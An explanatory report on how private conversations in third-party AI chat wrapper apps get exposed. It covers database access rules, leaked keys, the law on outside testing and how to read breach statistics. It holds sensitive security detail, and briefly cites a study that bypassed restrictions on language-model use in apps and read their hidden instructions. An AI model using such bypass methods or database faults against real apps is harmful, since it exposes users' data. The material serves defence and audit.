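# How exposed private AI conversations are in third-party chat apps, and who answers for it

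## What a wrapper app is and where it keeps a conversation

A wrapper is an app that sends its users' messages to another company's AI model and shows the replies under its own brand. The company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the model provider. Wrappers reach the model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper from the Turkish company Codeway, made news in January 2026 because strangers could read its database. 404 Media, in *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, calls it a "wrapper" over models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

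A first-party app is a chat app from the model provider itself, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so one company both runs the model and stores the chat. A wrapper divides those jobs between companies, often more than two. It may rent a ready-made backend (the servers, databases and file stores behind the app) from a backend host such as Google Firebase, which Codeway used, or Supabase. It may also buy its models through an aggregator, a wrapper or reseller that offers many providers' models through one account. Aggregators that serve developers are also called "gateways" or "routers", and *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes their inner workings as "largely non-transparent".

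### Why people use wrappers

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 but had no phone app until May 2023, when it released one for the iPhone. Its Android app was still not out in June. In the meantime, other developers released wrapper apps. In *AI Chatbots Are Flooding the App Store and Google Play* (2023), Appfigures counted 398 new apps with "chatbot" in their names between January and late March 2023, compared with 70 in all of 2022. *ChatGPT Lags Behind 3rd Party Apps* (Ariel, 2023), also from Appfigures, tracked the weekly revenue of the top three unofficial ChatGPT apps before and after the official iPhone app launched.

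Official apps have long been available, but many people search app stores for "AI" rather than a company's name. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that US downloads from searches for "AI" had risen steeply over two years, and that more than 200,000 apps now mention AI in their descriptions. Someone who searches that way can easily end up with a wrapper without knowing it.

Others choose a wrapper deliberately because one subscription gives them access to several companies' models. The Google Play page for Deep Flow Apps' *Chat AI* advertises Claude Fable 5.1 as the latest addition to its models. Price is a less clear reason. heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that several AI apps in Apple's store have drawn criticism for expensive subscriptions to services that users could get for much less from ChatGPT directly, but Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo,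 offers smaller OpenAI and Anthropic models for free. Some people want a companion more than a tool, and they tell it things they would not type into a search box. Chat AI's store description, reproduced in AppGoblin's *Chat AI*, promises "an AI that understands you, adapts to your mood", and Codeway's app let users name the chatbot.

Wrapper apps are easy to build. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (Hau, Hassan and Zhou, 2025) examined 149 open-source Android apps that use language models. More than half were chatbots, 132 relied on a provider's API, and 101 had a single contributor. Most of the apps were small hobby projects, so they are weak evidence about who runs the popular ones.

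The size of the wrapper market is hard to estimate. Sensor Tower reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Wrappers share the rest with Claude and every other first-party app. That is a small share of a very large market, in which ChatGPT alone reached a billion monthly active users in May. Sensor Tower also projected about 10 billion downloads in the first half of 2026 for apps that mention AI, but that total includes ChatGPT and any photo editor with an AI feature, so it is only a loose upper limit on wrapper downloads.

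Figures for single apps need the same care, because downloads, claimed users and active users are different numbers. A download count includes people who opened the app once and removed it. An active-user count covers only people who opened it in a given period, usually a month. A claimed-user figure is whatever number the company chooses to advertise. App Pricing Lab's *ChatOn* reproduces store text in which the wrapper ChatOn claims nearly 100 million downloads and over 96 million users, which makes sense only if almost everyone who ever installed it still counts as a user. Codeway claimed more than 50 million users, while the researcher who found its database reported records from more than 25 million. The number of people with stored conversations matters most for judging exposure. It can be larger than the number of active users, since deleting an app from a phone does not by itself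 delete anything from the company's servers.

### The path of one message

Suppose a woman asks a wrapper whether a new medicine is safe with the antidepressant she takes. The app on her phone sends the question, with a token that identifies her account, over an encrypted connection to the wrapper's backend. The backend decrypts the question because it has to handle the text in readable form. It then fetches the earlier messages in the conversation from its database and adds the wrapper's instructions for the model. It attaches the wrapper's API key, a password that identifies which customer to bill, and sends everything to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The provider runs the model and returns the reply. The backend saves the question and the reply, then sends the reply to her phone.

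If the wrapper buys its models through an aggregator, the message also passes through the aggregator's router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the incoming encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider. The router therefore handles the full request and reply as plain text. Its operator can read everything, and a dishonest operator could alter the reply. The paper is about routers for coding tools, but a wrapper's own backend is in the same position.

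The backend has to fetch the old messages because the providers' APIs are stateless by default, meaning they carry nothing over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to "send the full conversation history with each request", and OpenAI's guide for developers likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". When the woman follows up with "and if I skip a dose?", the model can make sense of the question only if the wrapper sends the earlier exchange with it, so somebody has to store that exchange between requests.

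The wrapper app usually stores the conversation. *Chatbot Message Persistence*, a guide for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI apps, shows developers how to store and load messages, which it calls "crucial for most AI chatbots." The guide warns that it does not cover authorization, so a developer who does nothing beyond it will have an app that stores conversations without checking who is allowed to read them.

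A wrapper can also leave storage to the provider or to the user's phone. OpenAI now offers a "conversation object" that it keeps until the developer deletes it, which could replace the wrapper's own archive. Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a thread within an hour of its last use, so it saves the wrapper some resending during a live chat but cannot restore one from last week. The 132 API-based apps that Hau and colleagues studied call the provider directly, without a backend, and the history can stay on the phone. Companies that sell subscriptions still have good reasons to put a server between the app and the provider, because anyone can extract a shared API key from the app and customers who change phones expect to find their old chats.

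### Where the copies remain

By the time the woman reads her answer, copies of the exchange may exist in all of these places:

- Her phone, where the app may store the conversation and a phone backup may duplicate it.
- The wrapper's database. Mintlify hosts documentation for a widely available chatbot template, and its layout is simple: one table for users, including their email addresses, and others for chats and messages.
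- The wrapper's file store. The same template puts uploads in a separate service from the text. A photo of a prescription would sit there, under its own access rule (a setting that says who may read or write which records), so a developer can lock the database and still leave the files open.
- The wrapper's logs. Servers routinely record the requests they handle, and a developer who is hunting a fault may record the message text as well.
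- Analytics and advertising companies. When AppGoblin scanned Chat AI in August 2026, it found code from two advertising networks, two product-analytics companies and one company that traces which advert led to an installation. Such code often reports only events, such as a purchase, and its presence does not prove that any message text leaves the app. Stated policies are not much comfort, though: the survey *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026) cites research that found thousands of apps with language models collecting sensitive information against their own privacy policies.
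- An aggregator, if there is one. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, says it stores no prompts or replies unless the customer opts in, with exceptions for abuse prevention and suspected child abuse material. It does keep metadata, such as the length and timing of each request.
- The model provider. By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets no storage of conversations as the default, but 30 days for its Claude Fable and Mythos models and up to two years for content that its safety systems flag.

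The copy in the wrapper's database is usually the one to worry about. The provider also receives the whole conversation, because the wrapper resends it, but under the wrapper's API key rather than the woman's account. Unless the wrapper passes on an identifier or she gives her name in the text, the provider has no direct way to tell who she is. The wrapper stores both her account and the conversation, for as long as its operator chooses. The Codeway database, for example, held each user's complete chat history with timestamps, the name the user had given the chatbot, the settings, and the model in use, according to 404 Media.

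A provider's promise to delete API data does not cover the copy a wrapper app keeps. OpenAI can erase its log on the thirtieth day as promised, and the same conversation will still be in the wrapper's database, on servers that OpenAI does not control. A wrapper that reassures its users by citing the provider's retention policy may be describing that policy accurately without telling them how long it keeps its own copy.

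A wrapper app does not have to keep a readable archive of its users' chats. DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* describes a wrapper that stores no chats by default and removes users' IP addresses (the numbers that identify their internet connections) before it contacts the model provider. Users who want their history on several devices can turn on syncing, and DuckDuckGo then holds the chats in an encrypted form that it cannot read. This is the company's own account, but it describes a workable product that offers several providers' models without a readable archive.

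### Exposure, breach and misuse

News reports tend to use "leak" for three different things. An exposure is a state in which outsiders could read data, whether or not anyone did. If the access rule on a wrapper app's database lets any account holder open every other user's chats, those chats are exposed from the first day. A breach is a security failure that leads to loss of personal data or unauthorised access to it, such as when a stranger signs up, discovers the fault and downloads ten thousand conversations. Misuse is what someone then does with the content. For example, the stranger finds a woman's question about antidepressants beside her email address and writes to her demanding money.

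An exposure does not have to lead to a breach, or a breach to misuse. An exposure can be fixed before anyone reads the data, and misuse can happen without an open database, as when an employee with authorised access looks up a former partner's chats. An outsider can often demonstrate an exposure with a simple test, but establishing a breach normally requires an admission from the person who got in or the server's access records, which only the wrapper or its backend host may have. The Codeway researcher made such an admission when he told 404 Media that he had extracted about a million messages to analyse them. Somebody outside the company therefore did obtain private chats, though that alone does not indicate that anyone used them against the people who wrote them.

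Assessing a wrapper app means judging how likely it is that a stranger can read its conversation log, how bad that would be for the people in it, and who has to prevent such access.

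## Checking whether a chat app's storage is open to strangers

When a wrapper fetches chats through its own server, the phone never connects to the database. Backend hosts such as Firebase and Supabase also let the app send requests straight to the database over the internet, so the developer doesn't have to write a server in between. *Get started with Firestore Standard edition*, the setup guide for Firebase's main database, presents this as an ordinary way to build an app. A wrapper can mix the two designs, for example by sending new messages through a small server but loading the list of old chats directly from the database.

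An app that connects directly to a database has to contain the database's address and something to identify itself with. In Firebase these are a project identifier and an API key, and in Supabase a project address and a "publishable" key. Every copy of the app contains them by design, so anyone who installs the app has them too. Firebase tells developers that its keys only identify the project, for purposes like billing, and are safe to leave in an app's code. Supabase's *API keys* compares a project to a building with the publishable key taped to the front door, where "it only opens the lobby". So a report that an app "leaks its Firebase key" usually describes intended behavior.

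When an app sends a request, the host identifies the user from the sign-in token, if there is one, and reads or writes data only if the access rule allows it. Firebase's *Basic Security Rules* calls the rules "the only safeguard blocking access for malicious users". Firebase does have a second check, App Check, which tests whether a request comes from the developer's real app. This can stop a stranger's script, but it does not control which user may open which chat.

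### One table under three rules

Suppose a wrapper has three users. Ana has asked it about a rash, Ben about his debts and Chloe about leaving her job. The database holds one record for each chat, and each record includes the account ID of the person who wrote it. Dan has never used the app. The developer could write the rule for reading in three ways, given here in the language of Firestore, Firebase's main database:

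- Anyone: `allow read: if true`
- Any signed-in user: `allow read: if request.auth != null`
- Owner only: `allow read: if request.auth.uid == resource.data.author_uid`

| Who sends the request | Anyone | Any signed-in user | Owner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All three chats | All three chats | Ana's chat |
| Ben | All three chats | All three chats | Ben's chat |
| Chloe | All three chats | All three chats | Chloe's chat |
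| Dan, with no account | All three chats | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dan, after signing up | All three chats | All three chats | Nothing |

The second rule keeps Dan out only until he signs up, and anyone can sign up for a consumer app. The same rule might be reasonable in an office tool where an administrator creates every account.

Under all three rules, the app requests Ana's chats when she opens it and shows them to her. A developer who tests by using the app normally will never notice a difference between the rules, which probably helps explain how such a plain mistake survives in a finished product.

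The hosts also handle forbidden requests differently. If Ben's phone requests the whole table under the owner-only rule, Firestore rejects the request because, according to Google Cloud's *Test security rules*, a request fails entirely if the rules deny any part of it. Supabase adds the rule to the request as a filter, so Ben receives his own chat and no error.

Write access needs its own rule because many of the hosts' sample rules cover reading and writing together, so a developer who copies an open one also lets strangers alter or delete records. In a chat app, a stranger could plant a false answer about a medicine in somebody's history. An owner-only rule for changes has to check who owns the record both before and after the change. Otherwise Ben could write a chat and reassign it to Ana.

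### How each fault opens the store

The simplest fault is a rule that lets anyone read the data. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* warns that under such a rule, anyone who guesses the project identifier can steal, change or delete the data. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) attributes the Codeway exposure to a "well-known and documented Firebase misconfiguration" and lists public rules among the most common misconfigurations, but does not specify which one Codeway had.

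A rule that admits any signed-in user is easier to miss because it appears to restrict access. Quittr, an app for men who want to stop watching pornography, had this fault. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* reports that anyone could become an "authenticated" user and reach the app's storage, which held users' ages and written confessions. A variant of the rule admits only users with email addresses from a certain domain. Google Cloud points out that this fails if the app never verifies the address, since a stranger can type one in.

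Rules can also conflict with each other. *避免不安全的规则*, Firebase's Chinese-language guide to avoiding insecure rules, explains that in the older Realtime Database, a rule on a parent folder overrides the rules on the folders inside it. If a developer opens the parent folder but writes "no reading" on the chats folder inside it, the database ignores the inner rule, and the chats stay open even though the developer may believe they are closed.

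Supabase runs on the database PostgreSQL, which makes two checks. A grant determines whether a type of user can access a table, and row-level security determines which rows they can access. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that without row-level security, all rows are equally available to anyone with access to the table. Supabase's *Row Level Security* adds that on existing projects every new table starts with full grants, even for visitors who have not signed in. On such a project, a chats table without row-level security is open to anyone. Turning on row-level security closes the table until the developer writes a policy, but a policy that is true for everybody opens it again. A view, which is a saved query that apps can read like a table, can also expose chats because by default it runs with its creator's rights and bypasses row-level security. A developer could secure the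 chats table properly and still expose everyone's recent chats by adding a view of them for a support screen.

Both hosts call their file stores buckets. Supabase's *Storage Buckets* explains that anyone who has a file's web address can fetch it from a public bucket, while uploading and deleting still need permission. That is fine for profile pictures, but it leaves a photo of a prescription protected only by its address, and addresses end up in browser histories, server logs and forwarded messages. A public bucket is still less serious than an open table as long as the addresses are hard to guess, because a stranger needs the address of each file.

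A wrapper that puts its own server in front of the database can avoid all of these faults and still expose every chat. Suppose the app asks the server for chat 1041, and the server checks that the user has signed in but not that the chat belongs to them. Any user can then read any chat by changing the number. This is called broken object-level authorisation, or an insecure direct object reference, and it comes first in the 2023 list of API risks from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security. The database's own rules usually don't prevent it, because the server tends to connect with a privileged key that bypasses them. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends checking permission on every request, taking the user's identity from the session instead of from anything the app sends, and using long random identifiers. Random identifiers are harder to guess, but without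 the permission check, any user who obtains a chat's identifier can still read that chat.

### Secrets inside the app

A hard-coded secret is a password or private key that the developer has left in the app's code, where anyone who unpacks the app can find it. Unlike the public keys described above, Supabase's secret key bypasses every row-level security policy in the project. Firebase's equivalent, the credential a developer's own server uses, works even when the rules deny access to every app. A wrapper with correct rules can therefore still expose its whole archive if one of these secrets is in its code.

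Some developers paste the key in for convenience. Others publish it by accident when they build the app. Many web frameworks put settings whose names start with a certain prefix into the code that every visitor downloads, and keep the rest on the server. Supabase warns developers never to put that prefix on a secret key, because the build tool will then ship it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the pages of about ten million websites for working keys and found 1,748, including 181 for OpenAI. Among the keys in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in the bundled files that build tools produce, so a search of the developer's original code could easily have missed them. The keys had been public for an average of twelve months.

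A stolen key to a model provider lets a thief run up the developer's bill but does not open the app's own database, while a key to the app's backend may. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a productivity chatbot that shipped with an OpenAI token and a Google Cloud private key. The Google key gave access to the developer's invoicing project. Oversecured, which sells scanners for this kind of fault, says conversations could also be at risk if that project held user data, but it does not report finding any there.

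A Firebase key does need protection in one case, when the developer also lets it open Google's Gemini models, which use the same format of key. The public key in the app then works as a password to a paid AI service. Firebase tells developers never to allow this.

### Whether the hosts' defaults are to blame

404 Media wrote that Firebase "by default makes it easy" for anyone to become an authenticated user with access to an app's storage. Google told a researcher who had reported thousands of open databases that "access defaults to private". Google was describing the rule on a new database, while 404 Media was describing how easily a stranger can get an account. A stranger's account is harmless if the rule lets users reach only their own data. The exposure requires both open sign-up, which nearly every consumer app wants, and a rule someone has written that gives every account the same access.

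Google's answer is accurate but leaves out the setup guide. A developer who creates a Firestore database picks one of two starting modes. Production mode refuses every request from an app, and test mode lets anyone read and overwrite the data. The guide tells developers building for the web, Apple devices or Android, whose apps will connect directly to the database, to select test mode.

Test mode's open access expires after 30 days, according to *Client Access to Firestore Expired*, FlutterFlow's guidance for users of its app-building tool. A forum post, *You chose to start developing in Test Mode*, reproduces the email that Firebase sends three days before the cut-off. The email tells the developer to write strong rules, but the poster had followed a tutorial and did not know what to do. Expiry protects abandoned databases, but the developer of a live app has only a few days after the email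 to change the rules, and the quickest way to keep the app working is a one-line rule that admits any signed-in user. It is not known how many exposures began that way.

Older or inconsistent documentation adds to the confusion. An undated page in the documentation for Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, gives the default as access for any signed-in user. Firebase's page on basic rules describes the locked mode for Cloud Storage, its file store, as open to signed-in users, but the sample code beneath that description denies everyone access.

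Supabase has been changing its defaults. Supabase (2026) announced in April that new tables would no longer be reachable from apps until the developer grants access. The reason it gave was that AI coding tools and scripts now create many tables without a human reviewing them. The starting positions are now as follows:

| Store | How a new one starts |
|---|---|
| Firestore and Realtime Database | The developer chooses: closed to all apps, or open to everyone (test mode) |
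| Firebase Cloud Storage | The same choice, but the documentation disagrees on what "locked" means |
| Supabase table, newer project | Closed to apps until the developer grants access (default for new projects from 30 May 2026, in stages) |
| Supabase table, older project | Reachable by apps automatically, unless the owner has switched this off or Supabase has applied the new default |
| Supabase file bucket | Private |

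Supabase set 30 October 2026 as the date for extending the change to older projects. Supabase's *Securing your API* still describes automatic grants on those projects, so an owner should check the setting rather than rely on the date. Tables that already exist keep their old grants even after the change. Row-level security is on for tables created in Supabase's dashboard, but the developer has to turn it on for tables created with database commands or another tool.

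### The owner's check

An owner can find most of these faults in an afternoon without special tools. The order of the steps matters because a test covers only the stores the owner remembered to include.

1. List the stores. A Firebase project can contain several databases as well as file buckets, and each needs rules of its own. In Supabase, the list should cover tables, views, buckets and any database functions that apps can call. The dashboard marks which tables apps can reach, and a built-in Security Advisor flags common mistakes. The owner should add every server address that returns chats or files, old test projects that may hold real data, and the company's other apps. The Codeway exposure also reached users of the company's other products, according to Malwarebytes.

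2. Test with two dummy accounts. The first account writes a chat with a recognisable phrase and uploads a file. The owner then tries to read, change and delete both items as the second account, and again without signing in. Tapping through the app's screens is not enough, since the app asks only for the current user's chats, so a developer has to send the requests with test code. Every attempt should fail, and the first account should still be able to do all of these things. That last part matters because an empty answer can mean that the rule worked or that the test looked in the wrong place. Supabase's sample tests deal with this by signing back in as the owner after each blocked change and confirming that the record is intact.

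3. Run the rules simulator. Firebase's console includes a Rules Playground, where the owner picks a record, an action and a type of user, and sees whether the rules would allow it. Firebase warns that the playground cannot capture every case. A local copy of the database, called an emulator, can run a full set of tests automatically. Supabase introduced a similar tool as a preview in April 2026, according to Supabase's *Changelog* (2026). It runs only read requests, so writing still needs separate tests. Neither simulator can find a fault in the company's own server.

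4. Repeat after each release. A new feature often brings a new table, and a new table brings a new chance to forget the rule. Rules can also slip backwards: a developer who fixes one in the web console may lose the fix when a colleague uploads an older rules file. Each release is also the time to search the finished app, and not only its source code, for secret keys.

A clean result shows only that the stores on the owner's list refused the requests the owner tried that day. It cannot rule out an earlier exposure. Auditors and journalists usually cannot run the check themselves, but they can ask the company for the list of stores, the date of the last two-account test and the app release it covered. A company that has run the check should be able to answer quickly.

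### What outsiders may test

Researchers who look for exposed databases uninvited can limit the intrusion. For *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances* (MrBruh, 2026), the researcher counted the user records in each database without requesting the records themselves, then emailed the developers. He acknowledges that a count does not reveal what kind of data the records contain. The Codeway researcher could describe what people had written, but only by collecting a great many private conversations. A sample that large seems unnecessary, since a count and one record from the researcher's own test account would have proved the fault.

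Demir and colleagues took similar care with keys. They tested whether a key still worked by sending the service a harmless request and checking whether it accepted the key, without examining or storing any data that came back. Their warning emails included only the first part of each key, in case the wrong person opened them. About half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks.

Researchers disagree about whether to name exposed apps before they are fixed. Oversecured withheld the names of the apps it examined because the faults were still open, and 404 Media withheld Quittr's name until the company had fixed the problem. The researcher who reported on Codeway runs a public registry that lists affected apps and removes them once they are fixed. Naming an exposed app warns its users, who otherwise have no way to know, but it also tells attackers where to look. Several people had privately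 warned Quittr for months without result, which is the best argument for some kind of deadline after which an app is named.

A test can be unlawful even if it is done carefully. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written policy can deny access or only a technical barrier can. It is therefore unclear whether the Act forbids opening a private database that has no working lock. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

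European law is no safer for researchers. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit the basic offence by using a computer with intent to reach data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if no security measure blocks the way. The Act as passed has no defence for research. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to punish intentional access that gets past a security measure, so it may not cover someone who finds an open database. Using a password without permission may still be punished, even if the password is widely available. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a database password that he had found in a company's software, although the company had shipped the password to all its customers.

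The reliable protection is permission, either through a written agreement with the app's owner or through a published disclosure policy, in which a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who keep to its conditions. Such policies typically require people to use only their own accounts, stop as soon as they see someone else's data, keep no copies and allow time for a fix. Some websites publish a file called security.txt that describes how to report a fault, but an address for reports is not permission to test. Permission also has to come from the company whose app is being tested. Google can invite researchers to test Firebase, but that does not authorise them to test a wrapper that stores its chats there.

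## Counting exposed apps without being misled

Despite the legal risk, researchers and security companies have scanned thousands of apps and published the share they found open, which ranges from under 1% to 99%. Nobody is known to have tested a random sample of wrappers, so none of these percentages gives the chance that a particular wrapper's chats are open to strangers. The results differ mainly because the researchers chose different kinds of apps, looked for different faults and divided by different totals.

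### The Firehound registry

The 99% comes from Firehound, a public registry of leaking iPhone apps run by the security lab CovertLabs. When heise looked, Firehound listed 198 apps, and outsiders could reach data in 196 of them. Many were AI apps, but the list also included health, education and entertainment apps. heise describes the criteria for checking apps as unclear.

A registry of leaks mostly lists apps in which somebody has already found a leak, but Intelligibberish's *Android AI Apps Leaked 730TB of User Data* presents CovertLabs' registry as a test of 198 AI apps that 196 failed. If CovertLabs had scanned 400 apps and found 196 exposed, the failure rate would be 49%. If it had scanned 20,000 and found the same 196, the rate would be about 1%. The registry could look identical in both cases, because apps that pass are usually left off it.

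Because repaired apps leave the registry, the share of open apps would drift towards 100% even if it had begun as a fair sample.

Firehound supports a minimum count, since CovertLabs found accessible data in at least 196 iPhone apps. The list is also useful to people who find their own app on it. An app's absence is much less informative, because CovertLabs may never have checked the app, or may have taken it off the list after a fix that came too late for some users.

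### Half of 200 iPhone apps

The researcher who found the Codeway exposure, whom Malwarebytes calls Harry, built a tool that scans apps for misconfigured Firebase backends. He reportedly scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the fault in 103, which together exposed tens of millions of stored files. Unlike the Firehound figure, this one gives a failure rate for the scanned apps, because the 200 include those that passed.

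The rate is 103 divided by 200, or 51.5%. If the 200 were a random sample, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.515 × 0.485 ÷ 200), which is about 7 percentage points. The true rate would then probably lie between about 45% and 58%. (The 1.96 gives a 95% interval: a range calculated this way captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 random samples.)

That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and Malwarebytes does not explain how Harry picked his apps. If he took the first 200 results of a search for AI chat apps, 51.5% might be a fair estimate for the wrappers people find. If he took 200 apps that he already knew stored their data in Firebase, the figure leaves out every wrapper that uses something else. If, for example, half of all wrappers stored their data in Firebase and the rest were secure, the rate for all wrappers would be about 26%. If he started with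 apps that looked careless, the figure could be far too high even for Firebase apps.

Malwarebytes also describes Firehound as Harry's own registry, while heise credits it to CovertLabs. The two counts therefore probably come from the same work, and many of the 103 apps may be among the 196. Citing both as separate confirmation would likely count one researcher's findings twice.

### One Android app in 72

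MrBruh scanned far more apps for *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*. He took the 1.5 million most-downloaded Android apps in AndroZoo, a collection at the University of Luxembourg, and searched the latest version of each for Firebase settings. About 800,000 apps had valid ones. His scanner then tried to register a dummy account with each Firebase project and requested a count of the records in a collection called "users". If sign-up was closed, it requested the count without an account. He classed 11,126 projects as open, with 1.43 billion records in total.

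Dividing 11,126 by 800,000 gives 1.4%, or one app in 72. Dividing by all 1.5 million apps gives 0.7%. Random error is negligible in a sample this large, but the sample's size doesn't make either figure a better estimate for wrappers, because these were popular apps of every kind and most presumably have no chatbot.

Harry's 51.5% and MrBruh's 1.4% can both be correct. The choice of apps explains some of the gap. A torch app or puzzle game may have no accounts and nothing private to store, whereas a wrapper usually keeps conversations. A list weighted towards AI apps will therefore contain more databases worth testing, even if AI developers are no more careless than other developers.

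Many of MrBruh's 800,000 apps also could not have failed his test. He notes that a large portion use Firebase only for analytics, which means they have Firebase settings but no database of users. They still count in the denominator. He doesn't give the number of apps that do keep a "users" collection, but the arithmetic shows how much it matters:

| Share of the 800,000 apps with a "users" collection | Number of apps | Share of those that were open |
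|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800,000 | 1.4% |
| 25% | 200,000 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 13.9% |
| 2.7% | 21,600 | 51.5% |

For this to explain the whole gap, only about one in 37 of the apps with Firebase settings could have had such a collection. That seems low, though nobody has measured it. Apps without a database more likely explain only part of the gap, with the other differences explaining the rest.

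The count depends partly on the test. MrBruh's scanner asked for a single collection by name, so it would miss an exposed wrapper that keeps its accounts under "profiles", or one that locks "users" but leaves "chats" open. As he describes it, the test doesn't check file stores either, while Harry's results evidently included them, since Malwarebytes gives his total in files. But MrBruh's dummy account let him catch rules that admit any signed-in user, which a scan without an account would miss.

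His count may also be too high because an open "users" collection could contain public profiles, or almost nothing. Before emailing developers, he dropped the projects with fewer than ten users, which left about 9,900 emails to send. Roughly 1,200 of the 11,126 open projects may therefore have been test projects or abandoned apps. He never read the records, so he inferred their contents from an earlier scan of websites he had done with friends. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) summarises the findings of that scan, which included 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords. Those findings make it reasonable to believe that much of the 1.43 billion is personal data, but they don't establish what any one app exposed or provide evidence about chats.

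The total of 1.43 billion also counts records, not people, so somebody with accounts in ten open apps would appear ten times. A few large apps can dominate totals like this one. The open apps had about 2.6 billion downloads, and fifteen of them (five with 100 million each and ten with 50 million each) account for a billion. Most of these studies give a rate per app, which can therefore be low when a large share of users is affected, or high when only a small share is.

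### Counts of other faults

Some of the most alarming percentages about AI apps have little to do with whether strangers can read chats. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers bypassed at least one restriction on the use of the language model in 127 of 181 Android apps, or 70%. Developers had set these restrictions, such as a daily number of free questions, a list of permitted topics or a ban on harmful content.

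Someone who does this may be able to use the model for free and read the developer's hidden instructions but, as with a stolen model key, doesn't normally gain access to other people's conversations. This test therefore doesn't measure whether a wrapper's database leaves users' chats exposed.

The study is still useful because the same team measured the same broad problem twice and got very different rates. In the first count, people examined each app by hand and failed it if they found even one weak restriction. In the second, the team ran an automated tool on 2,950 apps and counted only the 120 (4%) for which it could write a working script that gave unrestricted access to the model. The apps also differed, so the change in test does not explain the whole drop from 70% to 4%. But the second figure does not show that the other 96% were secure, and the same caution applies to the apps that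 passed MrBruh's automated scan.

Intelligibberish reports that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, scanned 1.8 million Android apps, picked out 38,630 that advertised AI features, and found at least one hard-coded secret in 72% of those. The apps with secrets had an average of 5.1 each. However, 81% of the secrets related to Google Cloud, and the examples include project identifiers and Firebase database addresses, which were never secret. Because the 72% figure counts both public settings and dangerous private keys, we can't work out from it what share of the apps exposed dangerous keys.

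The study also reports a rate of about 70% for 156,000 iPhone apps in its wider research, so the AI apps do not stand out much. The comparison is loose because the two samples come from different stores, but it does not support the idea that AI developers are unusually bad at hiding keys.

Cybernews' count of open databases is a closer measure of exposed chats. It found 285 Firebase databases that required no authentication. If they all belonged to the 38,630 AI apps, as the account implies, that is 0.7%. About 27,800 apps, or 72%, had a "secret" by the study's definition, roughly 98 for every open database. A headline about the 72% would greatly exaggerate how many chat archives were open. The 0.7% probably understates the problem, because it leaves out databases that admit anyone who signs up, other hosts, and open file stores.

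The researchers found tables labelled "proof of concept" in 42% of the open databases, or about 120. Automated attack tools tend to leave such tables behind, so strangers had apparently already found and written to these databases. This suggests that even an obscure app's mistake can be noticed, though it doesn't establish that the strangers copied anything.

The share of apps that fail a security scan depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws* (2026) covers apps that people built by describing them to an AI tool, known as "vibe coding". The 98% figure includes apps with any flaw, and about half of the flaws found were low severity or informational. Only 173 of the apps, or 16%, had a critical flaw, which is not necessarily an open database.

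### Sixteen health chatbots

Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, come closer to testing how AI chat apps specifically store data. They searched Google Play for medical, fitness and general health chatbots in February 2025, found 81 apps, and added more from a manual search in March. They excluded apps that had no chatbot or charged for basic functions, which left 16. Two of these had more than 10 million installs, and the least installed had just over a thousand.

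An automated analysis of the apps' code flagged Firebase database misconfigurations in three of the 16 apps (19%), including one with over a million installs. The researchers collected no personal data and exploited no faults, so the finding does not establish that anyone could have read health conversations. The databases might have held chats, or only data such as app settings.

Sixteen apps is also a very small sample. If it were random, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 46%, using an exact method that suits small numbers better than the formula above. One more flagged app would have raised the rate to 25%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 12.5%. Some of the apps may also not be wrappers, since a health company can run its own model.

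It is useful mainly because the researchers explain how they chose the apps, so someone else could repeat the search, apply the same exclusions to several hundred apps, and get a much more precise estimate.

### The Lovable study

In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published a much larger study of apps built with Lovable, a Swedish service that turns a plain-English description into a working web app, often with Supabase as the backend. The study matters for wrappers because the makers of cheap AI apps may well use such tools. heise considers this a reasonable assumption but gives no figures.

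For *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026), researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026 and found 159,041. They then examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to anyone who opened the page, without a login. The researchers made some further read-only requests with the public key the pages used, but did not download whole databases.

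A page that sends records without a login may be working as its owner intended. A restaurant's website has to show its menu, and an online shop its products, to people who haven't signed up. So the 24,664 Supabase projects that send records this way, 71% of the total, can't all be counted as failures. The researchers found email addresses on 7,403 of these sites, but they caution that some were public contact addresses or test data.

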